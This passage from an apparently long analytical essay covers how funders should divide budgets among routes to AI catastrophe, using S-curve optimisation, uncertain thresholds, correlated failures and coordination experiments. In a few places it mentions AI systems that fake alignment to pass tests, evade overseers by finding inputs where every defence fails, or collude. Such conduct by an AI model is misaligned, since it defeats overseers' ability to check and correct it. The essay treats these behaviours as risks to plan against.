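This result holds only if the first units of effort achieve something. With a true threshold, below which effort achieves nothing, the efficient level is the threshold itself for any floor between 0 and 1. A funder therefore has reason to spread a small budget only if they believe that modest early work does a little good, and two funders can disagree about this even if both think that neglected routes almost certainly end in disaster.

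### Routes that differ

When routes have different curves, each has its own efficient level and best rate of gain. Funding them in order of that rate can leave a remainder that is hard to use well, as with the knapsack in the last section. Agrali and Geunes (2009), in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, proved that dividing one budget among different S-shaped curves is NP-hard. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, proved that a broader class of problems with many constraints is also hard, by showing that any method for solving them would also solve integer programming.

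Hardness matters less for a short list of dangers. If effort comes in whole units, the dynamic programming method for the knapsack needs only one change, which is to consider every possible amount x for each route instead of just zero and the threshold:

Vᵢ(b) = the largest value of Vᵢ₋₁(b − x) + gᵢ(x), for x from 0 to b

With six routes and 100 units, this takes about 31,000 comparisons. Slavík and Švígler have a faster method for curves that are convex up to a cap. It tries each route as the only partly funded one and solves an ordinary knapsack problem for the rest.

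For longer lists, the funder can find an upper limit on what any plan could achieve by replacing each log-gain curve with its *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve that never goes below it. For an S-shaped curve, the envelope is the tangent line up to the efficient level and the curve itself after that. Dividing a budget among concave curves is easy, because the funder can always give the next bit of effort to the route with the steepest envelope. The total log-gain from the envelopes is then at least as high as that of the best real plan.

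How far the real plan falls short depends on how many routes end up partway along their straight lines, where the envelope is higher than the actual return. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) studies a similar rule for deciding how many customer responses to collect on each item, and shows that it leaves at most one item partway along its line. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, prove more generally that, with a single budget, some solution of the envelope problem falls short of the true best by at most ρ, the largest gap between any curve and its envelope, however many curves there are.

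Udell and Boyd's theorem applies to sums, and the sum here is log survival, so a shortfall of at most ρ means the plan's chance of survival is at least e^(−ρ) times the best possible. For the curve in the worked example, ρ is 0.046, so the plan is at least 95.5% as good as the best one, even with a thousand routes. For a step with floor q, the guarantee is only q times the best, which is almost worthless when the floor is 1%. Udell and Boyd use a step function to show that no better general guarantee is possible.

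The theorem's guarantee holds for only some solutions of the envelope problem. With 1.68 units and the four identical routes, the even split is also a solution, because every route is on the same straight line. The envelope's value is 12.5%, but the even split achieves 10.9%, a larger gap than the guarantee allows. Udell and Boyd avoid such cases by choosing the solution that minimizes a random weighted sum of the efforts, which meets the guarantee with probability one.

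### Branch and bound

To find the best plan itself, Udell and Boyd use *branch and bound*, which splits the range of possible plans into parts and discards any part whose upper limit is below the value of a plan already found. Two routes are enough to show how it works. Route D has the curve from the worked example. Route E has a floor of 20% and needs three units to halve its remaining risk:

s(x) = 0.2 + 0.8(x/3)²/(1 + (x/3)²)

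The efficient levels are 0.83 for D and 1.90 for E, and D has the slightly better rate of gain. The budget is 2 units.

1. The envelope problem puts 0.85 on D and 1.15 on E. Its upper limit is 22.5%, but the real chance of survival under this plan is 21.5%. All of the gap comes from E, so the method splits the plans at 1.15 units on E.
2. If E gets 1.15 or less, the new upper limit is 21.5%. If E gets more, it is 22.4%, from a plan that gives D just 0.16.
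3. The method splits the second group at 0.16 units on D. If D gets more than that, the limit is 21.7%. If D gets less, the best plan puts everything on E, and its real value equals its limit, 22.3%.

Both of the other limits are below 22.3%, so putting everything on E must be best. The method had to solve five easy problems to prove this. Funding D first because of its better rate would have lost less than one percentage point, much less than ranking lost with routes A, B and C.

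In the worst case, the number of problems to solve grows exponentially with the number of routes, but Udell and Boyd found it far smaller in practice. For a bidder with a limited budget and 36 auctions, each with an S-shaped chance of winning, their program came within 0.01 of the best result after solving 17 problems. In nearly every auction, the best bid was either zero or high enough to cover the whole convex part of the curve, where returns increase.

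### A faster approximate method

Srivastava and Bullo study how to divide a human operator's time among surveillance camera feeds. They assume that the chance of judging a feed correctly is an S-shaped function of the time spent on it. They first suppose that time has a price. As the price rises, the best amount of time for one feed falls gradually, then drops to zero. If the curve starts at zero, as a log-gain curve does, the drop is from the efficient level to zero. On the curve from the worked example, the best effort shrinks to 0.83 as the price approaches 0.412 per unit, and at any higher price the route gets no effort.

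At a given price, then, only one nonzero amount is worth considering for each item, which turns the problem into an ordinary knapsack. The algorithm searches for the price that maximizes the value of the knapsack's divisible version. It then chooses items by a repaired ranking much like Chekuri and Fox's and gives any remainder to the most useful unfunded item. For routes D and E, it puts 1.90 units on E and the remaining 0.10 on D. Overall survival is 21.6%, slightly below the maximum of 22.3%.

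Srivastava and Bullo prove that their method achieves at least half of the best total. For log survival, this is the same guarantee as in the last section, √(S₀ × S*), which is only 14.9% for D and E. The proof also seems to need the extra assumption that no single amount the method considers is larger than the whole budget. Their later paper, *Knapsack problems with sigmoid utilities* (2014), extends the approach to several separate budgets, which is closer to the situation of foundations that each fund their own projects.

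### Sudden switches as the budget grows

Vaccination planners face a similar problem when doses are scarce. Each dose also protects people who don't receive it, and this indirect protection does not grow in proportion to doses. *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics* describes the best way to divide doses between two separate populations of different sizes. When there are very few doses, the smaller population should get all of them. Once it reaches its threshold, further doses go to the larger population. At a certain supply, the best plan switches to giving every dose to the larger population. Once that population reaches its own threshold, the smaller one starts to receive doses again. Planners should share doses in proportion to population only when there are enough to reach both thresholds.

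## Uncertain thresholds and dangers with a common cause

Nobody can estimate how much work would block a route to an AI catastrophe as confidently as epidemiologists can estimate how many vaccine doses a population needs. The case for blocking a few routes depended on the funder knowing how much work each route requires and on the routes being independent. Relaxing either assumption can change the best plan.

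### When the threshold is unknown

Suppose a route has a floor q, and let F(x) be the probability that its threshold is at most x. Effort x blocks the route with probability F(x) and otherwise leaves it at the floor, so the expected chance of surviving it is

s(x) = q + (1 − q)F(x)

Each possible threshold still produces a step, but the average over all of them climbs gradually.

Suppose a funder has ten units to spend on two routes, each with a floor of 50%. If the funder knows that both thresholds are 10, putting everything on one route gives an overall survival chance of 50%, compared with 25% for an even split. If each threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, independently of the other, five units have a 25% chance of blocking a route and ten units have a 50% chance. The even split then gives an overall survival chance of 0.625 × 0.625 = 39.1%, which is higher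 than the 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% from putting everything on one route.

The expected curve in this second case is a straight line, as in Elga and colleagues' model. They call steady returns unrealistic in most situations, because returns usually diminish. But a funder who thinks every threshold up to some limit is equally likely should plan as if returns were steady.

Other beliefs about the threshold give the expected curve other shapes. Its slope is (1 − q)f(x), where f is the probability density of the threshold, so returns increase wherever f is rising. The curve is S-shaped if f rises to a single peak at a positive x and then falls, as in a bell-shaped distribution centered there. If f falls from the start, as in an exponential distribution, returns diminish from the first unit.

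The better plan also depends on how uncertain the threshold is. Suppose the threshold has a median of 10 units and its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the threshold has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of 10, returns increase up to 6.2 units, and concentration gives 37.5% against 33.6% for the even split. If that two-in-three range extends to a factor of ten, returns increase only up to 0.05 units, and the even split wins by 47.7% to 37.5%. The two plans tie at a factor of about 2.5, so at this floor and budget, concentrating makes sense only for someone who can estimate the threshold more precisely than that.

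### The argument for logarithmic returns

For some problems, nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives examples such as building an economical fusion reactor and writing a concrete description of human values. The essay treats difficulty as a threshold and counts a problem as very uncertain if no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100, has more than about a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

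With uncertainty this broad, the probability is spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt approximates it as flat on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible difficulty a and a highest b. The chance that z units are enough is then

F(z) = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

If the threshold lies between 1 and 10,000 units, for example, five units have a 17.5% chance of blocking a route and ten have a 25% chance. With two such routes, a floor of 50% and ten units to divide, an even split gives a 34.5% chance that both routes are safe, while putting all ten units into one route gives 31.3%.

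The lowest plausible difficulty still acts as a threshold, because less effort than a achieves nothing. This limits how thinly a funder should spread the budget, but not by much. Write v for ln(x/a) and k for (1 − q)/(q ln(b/a)). The log gain is ln(1 + kv), and the tangent condition for the efficient level becomes

k/(1 + kv) = ln(1 + kv)

Since ln(1 + kv) is never less than kv/(1 + kv), v can't be more than 1. The efficient level is therefore at most e times a, or about 2.7 times the lowest plausible difficulty. In the example it is 2.6 units. With ten units and five such routes, the best plan is to fund four, but this gives 4.57%, hardly better than the 4.49% from funding all five. Funding only one gives 3.91%.

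Cotton-Barratt describes two cases in which the argument fails. If a task includes a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of effort, the likely thresholds may cluster just above 1,000, so there is again nearly a known threshold. If a slow but sure method takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point, which gives a reason to finish. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* adds that progress is logarithmic only if a problem's importance and tractability stay constant as resources grow.

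Cotton-Barratt also contrasts research with engineering, where people repeat a known task and can estimate the total cost. By this reasoning, blocking routes one by one makes more sense for work like extending DNA screening to every supplier than for alignment research.

A route may also contain many separate problems. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that actual returns to the whole field, not just expected returns, should then be roughly logarithmic. The argument requires that difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more useful to solve, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. In one example, people work in parallel on a hundred equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the last. After 1,000 units of effort, the rate of progress is about a quarter of what it was after 200, close to the fifth expected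 under logarithmic returns.

But this reasoning adds up the benefits of separate solutions. If a route stays open until people have solved every problem on it, the route has a single threshold equal to the sum of the problems' difficulties. One problem may account for nearly all of that sum, and then solving the others barely helps.

### What it is worth to learn the threshold

The plans so far commit the whole budget in advance. If people can tell when they have blocked a route, they can stop there and move the remaining effort to another. The table shows what this adds for two routes with a floor of 50%, independent thresholds and ten units of effort. In the columns headed "adaptive", the funder moves the remaining effort to the other route as soon as one is blocked.

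| Threshold | Fixed, even | Fixed, one route | Adaptive, even | Adaptive, one at a time | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 10 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| uniform, 0 to 20 | 39.1% | 37.5% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 50% |
| log-uniform, 1 to 10,000 | 34.5% | 31.3% | 35.3% | 33.5% | 38.2% |

In the middle row, working on one route at a time becomes better than working on both when the funder can see that a route is blocked. An adaptive funder stops working on a route once it is blocked, and so blocks both routes whenever the two thresholds add up to ten or less, whatever the order of work. The order affects only the chance of blocking at least one route, which is 50% if the funder works on one route first and 1 − 0.75² = 43.8% if the funder works on both equally.

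In the bottom row, working on both equally remains better. The results differ because the chance that the next unit will succeed changes differently under each distribution as work continues without success. Under the uniform distribution, it rises from 5% at the start to 10% after ten units, so the funder should keep working on the same route. Under the log-uniform distribution, it falls at first, from 5.9% after two units to 1.4% after ten, so the funder should switch to the route that has had less work.

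A study that revealed both thresholds before any other spending would be worth still more. In the uniform case, a funder who knows the thresholds and has b units left survives with probability 0.25 + b/40. When b is 5.6, this equals the 39.1% from the fixed even split, so the funder could spend up to 4.4 of the ten units on the study without being worse off.

Information has no value, however, if it would not change the plan. Suppose each threshold is either 5 or 15 with equal chance. The even split gives 56.25%, and knowing the thresholds would not improve on this, because no other plan does better in any of the possible cases.

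The adaptive plans also require people to recognise success. An AI system that pretends to be aligned may pass the same tests as one that is aligned, and a funder who is fooled will move on too early. For routes where success is hard to recognise, the two fixed columns may be the realistic ones.

Failure can also be hard to interpret, because it may mean a bad approach or a hard problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who tries different approaches to one problem without knowing whether each approach is sound or whether the problem is easy or hard. The best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, it would never be worth returning to an abandoned approach.

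Several routes may also be hard to block for the same reason, for instance if blocking them all depends on understanding what happens inside neural networks. Suppose the two routes in the uniform example share one unknown threshold. The fixed even split then gives 43.8% instead of 39.1%, because five units on each block either both routes or neither, and blocking one route is worth more when the other is blocked too. Fixed concentration stays at 37.5%. Working on one route at a time and watching for success gives 50%.

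### One hidden fact behind several dangers

The thresholds can be independent even if the dangers have a common cause. In the earlier example of five independent routes with a floor of 50%, blocking three raised the chance of survival from 3.1% to 25%. Suppose instead that one hidden fact, such as whether advanced AI systems tend to seek power, makes all five routes fatal or all five harmless, with equal probability. The chance of survival is then 50% with no effort. Blocking three routes leaves it at 50%, because the two open routes are still fatal in the bad case.

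An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose the world is equally likely to be hard or easy. The chance of surviving each unblocked route is 20% in a hard world and 80% in an easy one, and the routes are otherwise independent. Averaged over the two worlds, each route's floor is still 50%.

| Routes blocked | Independent | Hard or easy world | One hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 16.4% | 50% |
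| 1 | 6.3% | 20.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 26.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 34.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the risk on each route is held fixed, a common cause makes survival more likely but makes blocking only some of the routes less useful. Blocking three routes adds 21.9 percentage points to the chance of survival if the routes are independent, 17.6 in the intermediate case, and nothing if one fact decides whether all the routes are dangerous. Blocking the last remaining route adds 50 points in every case.

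This does not always strengthen the case for partial work on all five routes. To match blocking three routes, partial work has to remove about 52% of the danger on each route if the routes are independent, and 51% in the hard-or-easy case. That figure falls sharply only when the dependence is nearly complete. With a single hidden fact, any improvement on all five routes is enough.

Dangers can also be linked so that one is more likely when the other is absent. *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (2025), a paper on reliability engineering, notes that links between component lifetimes may lengthen or shorten the life of a system that needs all its components, depending on the type of link. Barak's point about restricting the best models suggests a harmful link between routes to catastrophe, since a world with less misuse may have more concentrated power. If exactly one of two routes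 is dangerous and nobody knows which, doing nothing means certain catastrophe, and blocking one route gives a 50% chance of survival. That is a gain of 50 percentage points, compared with 25 if the routes are independent and none if they share a single cause.

### Defences that fail together

Humanity has to survive every route, so for a given level of danger on each route, it is better if the dangers occur together. The opposite is true of defences on a single route, which back each other up and are much less useful if they fail together. In the earlier example of three layers that each fail half the time, the risk is 12.5% if they fail independently and 50% if they always fail together.

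Engineers call these common cause failures, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as multiple component failures from shared root causes. Even a modest overlap in causes can matter more than the number of layers. Suppose each of ten layers fails 10% of the time, and that in a fifth of cases the layers either all fail or all work, while in the rest they fail independently. All ten then fail together about 2% of the time, compared with once in ten billion if they were always independent. In the S-shaped curves above, shared failure puts a ceiling on the chance of surviving a route, and adding more of the same kind of defence can't raise that ceiling.

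Software gives some evidence of how often failures share a cause. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to one specification for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

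Redundancy still helped. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios had no failures. But the programs' failures were accidental mistakes on random inputs. An attacker, or an AI system trying to evade its overseers, would look for inputs on which every defence fails.

Relying on the same kind of AI at each stage may make the problem worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models write, protect and test software, they may all miss the same flaws. It also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors.

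### Do alignment techniques share their weaknesses?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked this question about seven techniques for aligning AI. They compared each technique with seven *failure modes*, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. These include sudden jumps in capability, early deception by the AI, collusion between AI systems, and dangerous generalisation, in which a system learns something in training that leads to harm in new situations. They based their judgements on arguments from the literature and ran no experiments.

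Three techniques fit most easily into current practice: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. They share almost all their weaknesses. All three have trouble with five of the failure modes, including deception and capability jumps, and the two that can rely on feedback from other AIs are also vulnerable to collusion.

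Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering involves finding and altering the internal patterns associated with concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both techniques. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose system.

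Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals. It would probably be less capable than ordinary systems for some time, so developers have a strong incentive not to use it. This kind of disadvantage is known as a *safety tax*, and Dung and Mai count unwillingness to accept it as a failure mode. This failure mode differs from the others because a second technique can't remove the first one's disadvantage, although it may catch deception that the first one misses.

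Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their selection "exemplary and not exhaustive". They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards that operate after training. Their text and table disagree in a few places. For example, the text treats deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, which builds up an AI's abilities by having a human break tasks into parts, but the table marks it as safe from both. More importantly, a list of shared failure modes doesn't show how likely they are or how often two techniques would fail together. The table is therefore better evidence that independence is a poor assumption than of how far the true figures depart from it.

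They often advise choosing a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. A simple calculation supports this. If the existing technique fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails independently 40% of the time leaves a 4% risk, even though it fails eight times as often on its own.

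### Work that protects several routes

If routes or defences have causes in common, a funder can work on those causes directly. Suppose there are n independent routes, each with floor q. Blocking one of them multiplies overall survival by 1/q. A broad project that raises the chance of surviving every route from q to p multiplies it by (p/q)ⁿ. The broad project is better when

p > q^((n−1)/n)

With five routes, the requirement is fairly modest:

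| Floor | Survival chance needed on each route | Share of each danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 14.9% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 19.2% |

The required share approaches one fifth at high floors. It is smaller at low floors, where the gains on the five routes compound more strongly.

Broad protection compares less favourably if the funder can also block other routes, because it adds nothing on a route that is already blocked. Suppose the five routes have a floor of 50%, the budget is 60 units, and a broad project costs 20 units, the same as blocking one route. The funder can block three routes, or block two and fund the broad project. Only three routes then benefit from the project, so to match blocking a third route it must raise each of them to 63%. That means removing 26% of the danger, rather than the 15% required when all five routes benefit.

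When one hidden fact decides whether all five routes are dangerous, broad work on that fact can raise the chance of survival even if work on single routes doesn't. Reducing the chance that the fact is unfavourable from 50% to 40% raises the chance of survival from 50% to 60%, while blocking four of the five routes leaves it at 50%.

Broad work can also include defences that don't depend on where a danger comes from. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in depth against human extinction*, distinguish between preventing catastrophes, responding to them before they become global, and being resilient enough to survive them. They find it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. They also discuss risk factors, conditions that weaken these defences without threatening extinction themselves. Reducing a risk factor could therefore help block several routes to catastrophe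 at once.

For a given reliability, a single broad defence is better than separate defences that fail independently on different routes, even though it may fail everywhere at once. With five independent routes and a floor of 50%, a separate defence on each route that works 70% of the time gives a 0.85⁵ = 44.4% chance of blocking all five. One defence that covers all five routes and works 70% of the time gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5⁵ = 70.9%, because its successes also come together. A second broad defence of the same reliability would raise this to 91.3% if it failed independently of the first, but would add nothing if the two always failed together.

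## How large the total budget should be, and who supplies it

A government or a large foundation decides how much to spend in total as well as how to divide it, and the money has other uses.

### Each blocked route makes the next one worth more

In the earlier example, five independent routes each have a floor of 50% and a threshold of 20 units. Blocking any one of them doubles the overall chance of survival, so blocking the fifth adds 16 times as many percentage points as blocking the first. Suppose the funder thinks that 20 units spent elsewhere would do as much good as raising the chance of survival by 10 percentage points.

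| Routes blocked | Overall survival | Points added by the latest route | Net gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | | 0 |
| 1 | 6.25% | 3.1 | −6.9 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 6.25 | −10.6 |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5 | −8.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 100% | 50 | 46.9 |

The best total is 100 units if the funder can afford it, and zero if the funder has only 60. Blocking three routes is still the best way to spend 60 units on these dangers, but at this price the money does more good elsewhere. A funder who assesses one project at a time would never start, because blocking the first route costs 10 points and adds only 3.1.

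At other prices the choice is still all or nothing. Blocking all five routes adds 96.9 points, so it is worthwhile if each route costs less than 19.4 points to block. Above that price the funder should block none, unless others have already blocked enough of them. If others have blocked three, for example, blocking the last two adds 75 points, so it is worthwhile at up to 37.5 points each.

This result does not require thresholds. Suppose instead that survival on each route rises in a straight line from 50% to 100% over 20 units, and that the funder splits every budget evenly. Budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 units then give overall survival of 7.8%, 16.8%, 32.8%, 59.0% and 100%. Each extra 20 units adds more than the last, even though returns on each route are steady, because progress on one route counts only if humanity survives the others.

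The effect is weak when every route is nearly safe. With a floor of 99%, blocking the first of the five routes adds 0.96 percentage points and blocking the last adds 1.

### When returns to the total budget diminish

Strongly diminishing returns on each route can cancel the effect. With an even split, overall survival is s(B/n)ⁿ, and its slope rises with the budget as long as

(n − 1)(s')² > −s''s

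Suppose each unit of effort removes the same fraction of a route's remaining risk. The slope s' is then a(1 − s) for some constant a, and s'' is −a²(1 − s), so the condition becomes

s < (n − 1)/n

With five routes, returns to the total budget increase until the chance of surviving each route reaches 80%, which makes overall survival about 33%. That threshold for overall survival is 25% with two routes and about 37% with very many. So if effort works this way, the total budget has increasing returns only while total risk is above roughly two thirds.

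With a single route, the condition never holds, and the best total is usually between nothing and everything. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) treats AI risk as a single route. In its baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over the next decade. Half of that risk would remain however much was spent, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones values a life at $10 million, as American regulators do, and gives no weight to future generations. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5% instead, the figure falls to 8.3%. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best level of spending averages above 8% of GDP, though spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

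Dividing Jones's 1% risk among five independent routes would hardly change this, since the chance of surviving each would be 99.8%, far above 80%. If total risk were 90%, however, the chance of surviving each route would start at 63%. A small programme could then look like a waste of money even if a large one were well worth the cost.

Jones notes that other deadly risks would enter the model as a heavier discount on the future, because people who are likely to die of something else gain less from surviving AI. If those risks are small, their effect on the baseline is small.

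### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the presence of other dangers makes averting one more valuable, because people survive the catastrophes but are poorer afterwards. In their two-period example, each of two dangers would halve future consumption. If protection were free, welfare would be −5 with no protection, −3 after averting one danger and −2 after averting both, so the first gain is 2 and the second is 1. For two deadly routes with a floor of 50%, by contrast, the first gain is 25 percentage points and the second is 50.

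Martin and Pindyck measure benefits by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would give up to avert a danger. In the earlier example, society would give up 33% of consumption to avert a danger if it were the only one. When a second danger exists, this rises to 40%, because consumption is worth more to people who expect to be poor. But society would give up only 60% to avert both. After paying 40% to avert one, it would pay a third of what remained to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it costs. Averting one danger is therefore better than averting both.

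Their full model has catastrophes that strike repeatedly and at random. The best policy averts the set that maximizes

V = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) × …]

with only the averted catastrophes included. B and K are the benefit and the cost in units of welfare. With moderate risk aversion (2 on the scale that economists use), B = w/(1 − w) and K = τ/(1 − τ), where w is willingness to pay and τ is the cost as a share of consumption. Adding catastrophe j to the set raises V only if

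Bⱼ/Kⱼ > 1 + the sum of the B's already in the set

so every catastrophe that society averts raises the hurdle for the next.

The hurdle explains why, in their example with one large catastrophe and two smaller ones, the best policy averts only the smaller two. The large one has B = 1 and K = 0.5, for a ratio of 2, and each smaller one has B = 0.6 and K = 0.25, for a ratio of 2.4. Once society has averted both smaller ones, the hurdle is 2.2, which is above the large one's ratio. A government that chose one project at a time would avert the large one first and then one of the smaller ones, scoring 1.39. It would stop there because the hurdle would be 2.6, above the remaining one's ratio of 2.4, and it would miss the best score of 1.41, which comes from averting only the smaller two.

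Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real dangers. With moderate risk aversion, the best policy averts five and leaves out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. Averting the climate catastrophe would cost 4% of consumption and society would pay up to 4.8%, but that benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 is below the hurdle of about 1.45. With much higher risk aversion, the best policy averts the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the estimates speculative, and the list changes too much with risk aversion to guide policy.

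These corner solutions arise because the costs are large. If all costs and benefits in the three-catastrophe example were small enough, averting all three would be best. But many small projects can add up to a large one. If averting each of 200 dangers cost 1.5% of consumption, averting them all would leave society with about 5% of what it had. In Martin and Pindyck's example with these costs and a willingness to pay of 2% for each danger, it is best to avert 17. If people's welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the projects are not interdependent, so each can be judged on its own.

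### Averting part of a catastrophe

Governments can often reduce a danger without removing it. In Martin and Pindyck's model, if eliminating a catastrophe brings a benefit of B, cutting its frequency by a fraction p brings a benefit of pB. The best policy then depends on how the cost rises with p.

If the first small reduction in a danger takes almost no effort and the last takes an impossible amount, every danger gets some effort. If reducing a danger in two stages takes the same total effort as reducing it all at once, usually at most one danger gets partial treatment, and the others get full treatment or none. This is because the same threshold applies to every danger, and only one is likely to meet it exactly.

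Allowing partial treatment can also reverse the priorities. Suppose one danger has B = 8 and K = 0.4 and another has B = 36 and K = 4. Without partial treatment, the best policy averts only the larger danger and scores 7.4. With it, the best policy averts the smaller danger completely, reduces the larger one by 37% and scores about 8.8.

### When one catastrophe ends everything

Some of the catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019) kill people, and the paper converts those deaths into lost consumption. By its figures, society would pay as much to avoid a given chance of death as to avoid a drop in consumption at least five times as large. The paper estimates that society would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. The conversion can't be extended to extinction because, taken literally, it would already count the death of a fifth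 of humanity as the loss of all consumption.

If any one catastrophe is final, benefits multiply instead of adding. Suppose society blocks a route by permanently giving up a share τ of its consumption, and values survival in proportion to the consumption that remains. Blocking a route with floor q then multiplies the value of the future by (1 − τ)/q. This is an improvement whenever

τ < 1 − q

whatever society does about the other routes. With a floor of 50%, it should give up as much as half of its consumption for each route. Costs and benefits both multiply, so there is no rising hurdle and no reason to stop halfway.

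The choice is again all-or-nothing if people pay in advance, whether or not they survive, as they do in Jones's model. Costs then add up while benefits multiply, as in the table of five routes. Work on AI risk is probably closer to this case, since most of the spending would come before anyone knew the outcome.

### Two funders who wait for each other

Several governments, companies and foundations pay for this work, and none controls the total. Suppose two routes each have a floor of 50%, and a different funder is responsible for each. Blocking a route costs its funder the equivalent of a 30-point drop in the chance of survival, and both funders value survival equally. The table shows one funder's result, which is the chance of survival in points minus that funder's own costs.

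| | Other funder blocks its route | Other funder holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 70 | 20 |
| Hold back | 50 | 25 |

Each funder should block its route if the other will, and hold back if the other won't. Both prefer 70 to 25, but they will end up with 25 if each expects the other to hold back. Hirshleifer's weakest-link goods create the same problem. In this example, a funder should go ahead as long as it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other will.

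The problem the two funders face depends on what it costs each of them to act. Below 25 points, each should act whatever the other does. Between 25 and 50, each needs only some assurance that the other will act. Between 50 and 75, both would still gain if both acted, but each would do better by letting the other act alone. At a cost of 60, for instance, each gets 40 if both act, but a funder who drops out while the other acts gets 50. Promises would not be enough here, so the funders would need a binding agreement.

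In the middle range, one funder can solve the problem by publicly going first. Once it has blocked its route, blocking the other is worth 50 points and costs 30. Fundraisers use a similar method when they announce a large early gift. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* describes a field experiment in which a university asked 3,000 households to support a capital campaign. Contributions were nearly six times as large when seed money covered 67% of the goal as when it covered 10%.

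### How separate budgets miss every threshold

Funders who all want to act can still waste their money. Suppose three funders have 20 units each, and each of the five routes has a threshold of 20. If each funder splits its money evenly, every route gets 12 units, which is short of the threshold, so survival stays at 3.1%. Each funder might think it was filling gaps that the others had left.

If the three funders agree to take a different route each, the chance of survival is 25%. Without any contact, they could still do fairly well by each choosing a route at random and funding it fully, which gives an average chance of survival of 18.3%. They would pick three different routes 48% of the time and exactly two routes another 48%. With six funders of 10 units each, choosing at random gives only 11.1%, because no funder can block a route alone and many would choose a route that no one else funds.

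Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, tested this kind of problem in the laboratory. In each of twelve rounds, the members of a group of four received 55 tokens apiece. They could keep them, at two points per token, or give them to a project that paid out only if the group gave it at least 132. A successful project paid every member one point per token given, plus a bonus, while a failed one returned nothing. Twelve groups faced each of these conditions:

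| Projects on offer | Rounds in which the group reached a threshold |
|---|---|
| One | 80.6% |
| Four identical | 47.9% |
| Four identical, one suggested at random | 63.2% |
| Four, one better than the rest | 80.6% |
| Four, one worse than the rest | 37.5% |

Having more projects to choose from hurt the groups, even though the extra projects were as good as the original. In the first round, none of the groups with four identical projects reached a threshold, compared with three quarters of those with a single project. People with four projects also gave less, an average of 28 tokens instead of 37. When one project was slightly worse than the rest, groups could most easily have agreed on that one, but people mostly ignored it and failed to agree on a better one.

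A random suggestion seemed to help, although the difference in how much people gave was not statistically significant. AI safety funders might therefore benefit from agreeing on an order of priority, even a partly arbitrary one. They can also talk to each other, which the participants could not. But funders often disagree about which danger is greatest, whereas the participants agreed about what the projects were worth. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) studied groups with this kind of disagreement. In their model, people want a joint project to succeed, so they prefer to give where they think others expect them to, which may not be the project they like best.

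Setting an official minimum for a project does not ensure that people will meet it. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, explain that a minimum size turns a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, which should be easier to solve. In their one-shot experiment, coordination often failed, and the minimums they imposed were "ineffective at best and often counterproductive".

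### What a small funder should do

A funder whose money is a tiny part of the total should usually give all of it to one route, even when the best overall plan funds several. Suppose everyone else has split the budget evenly among the earlier routes P, Q and R. An extra 1% of the budget multiplies overall survival by 1.012 if it goes to P, 1.0075 for Q and 1.006 for R. The gift is too small to change that order, so P should get all of it. If many small funders reason this way at the same time, P will get too much, so they should check what others have given before they choose.

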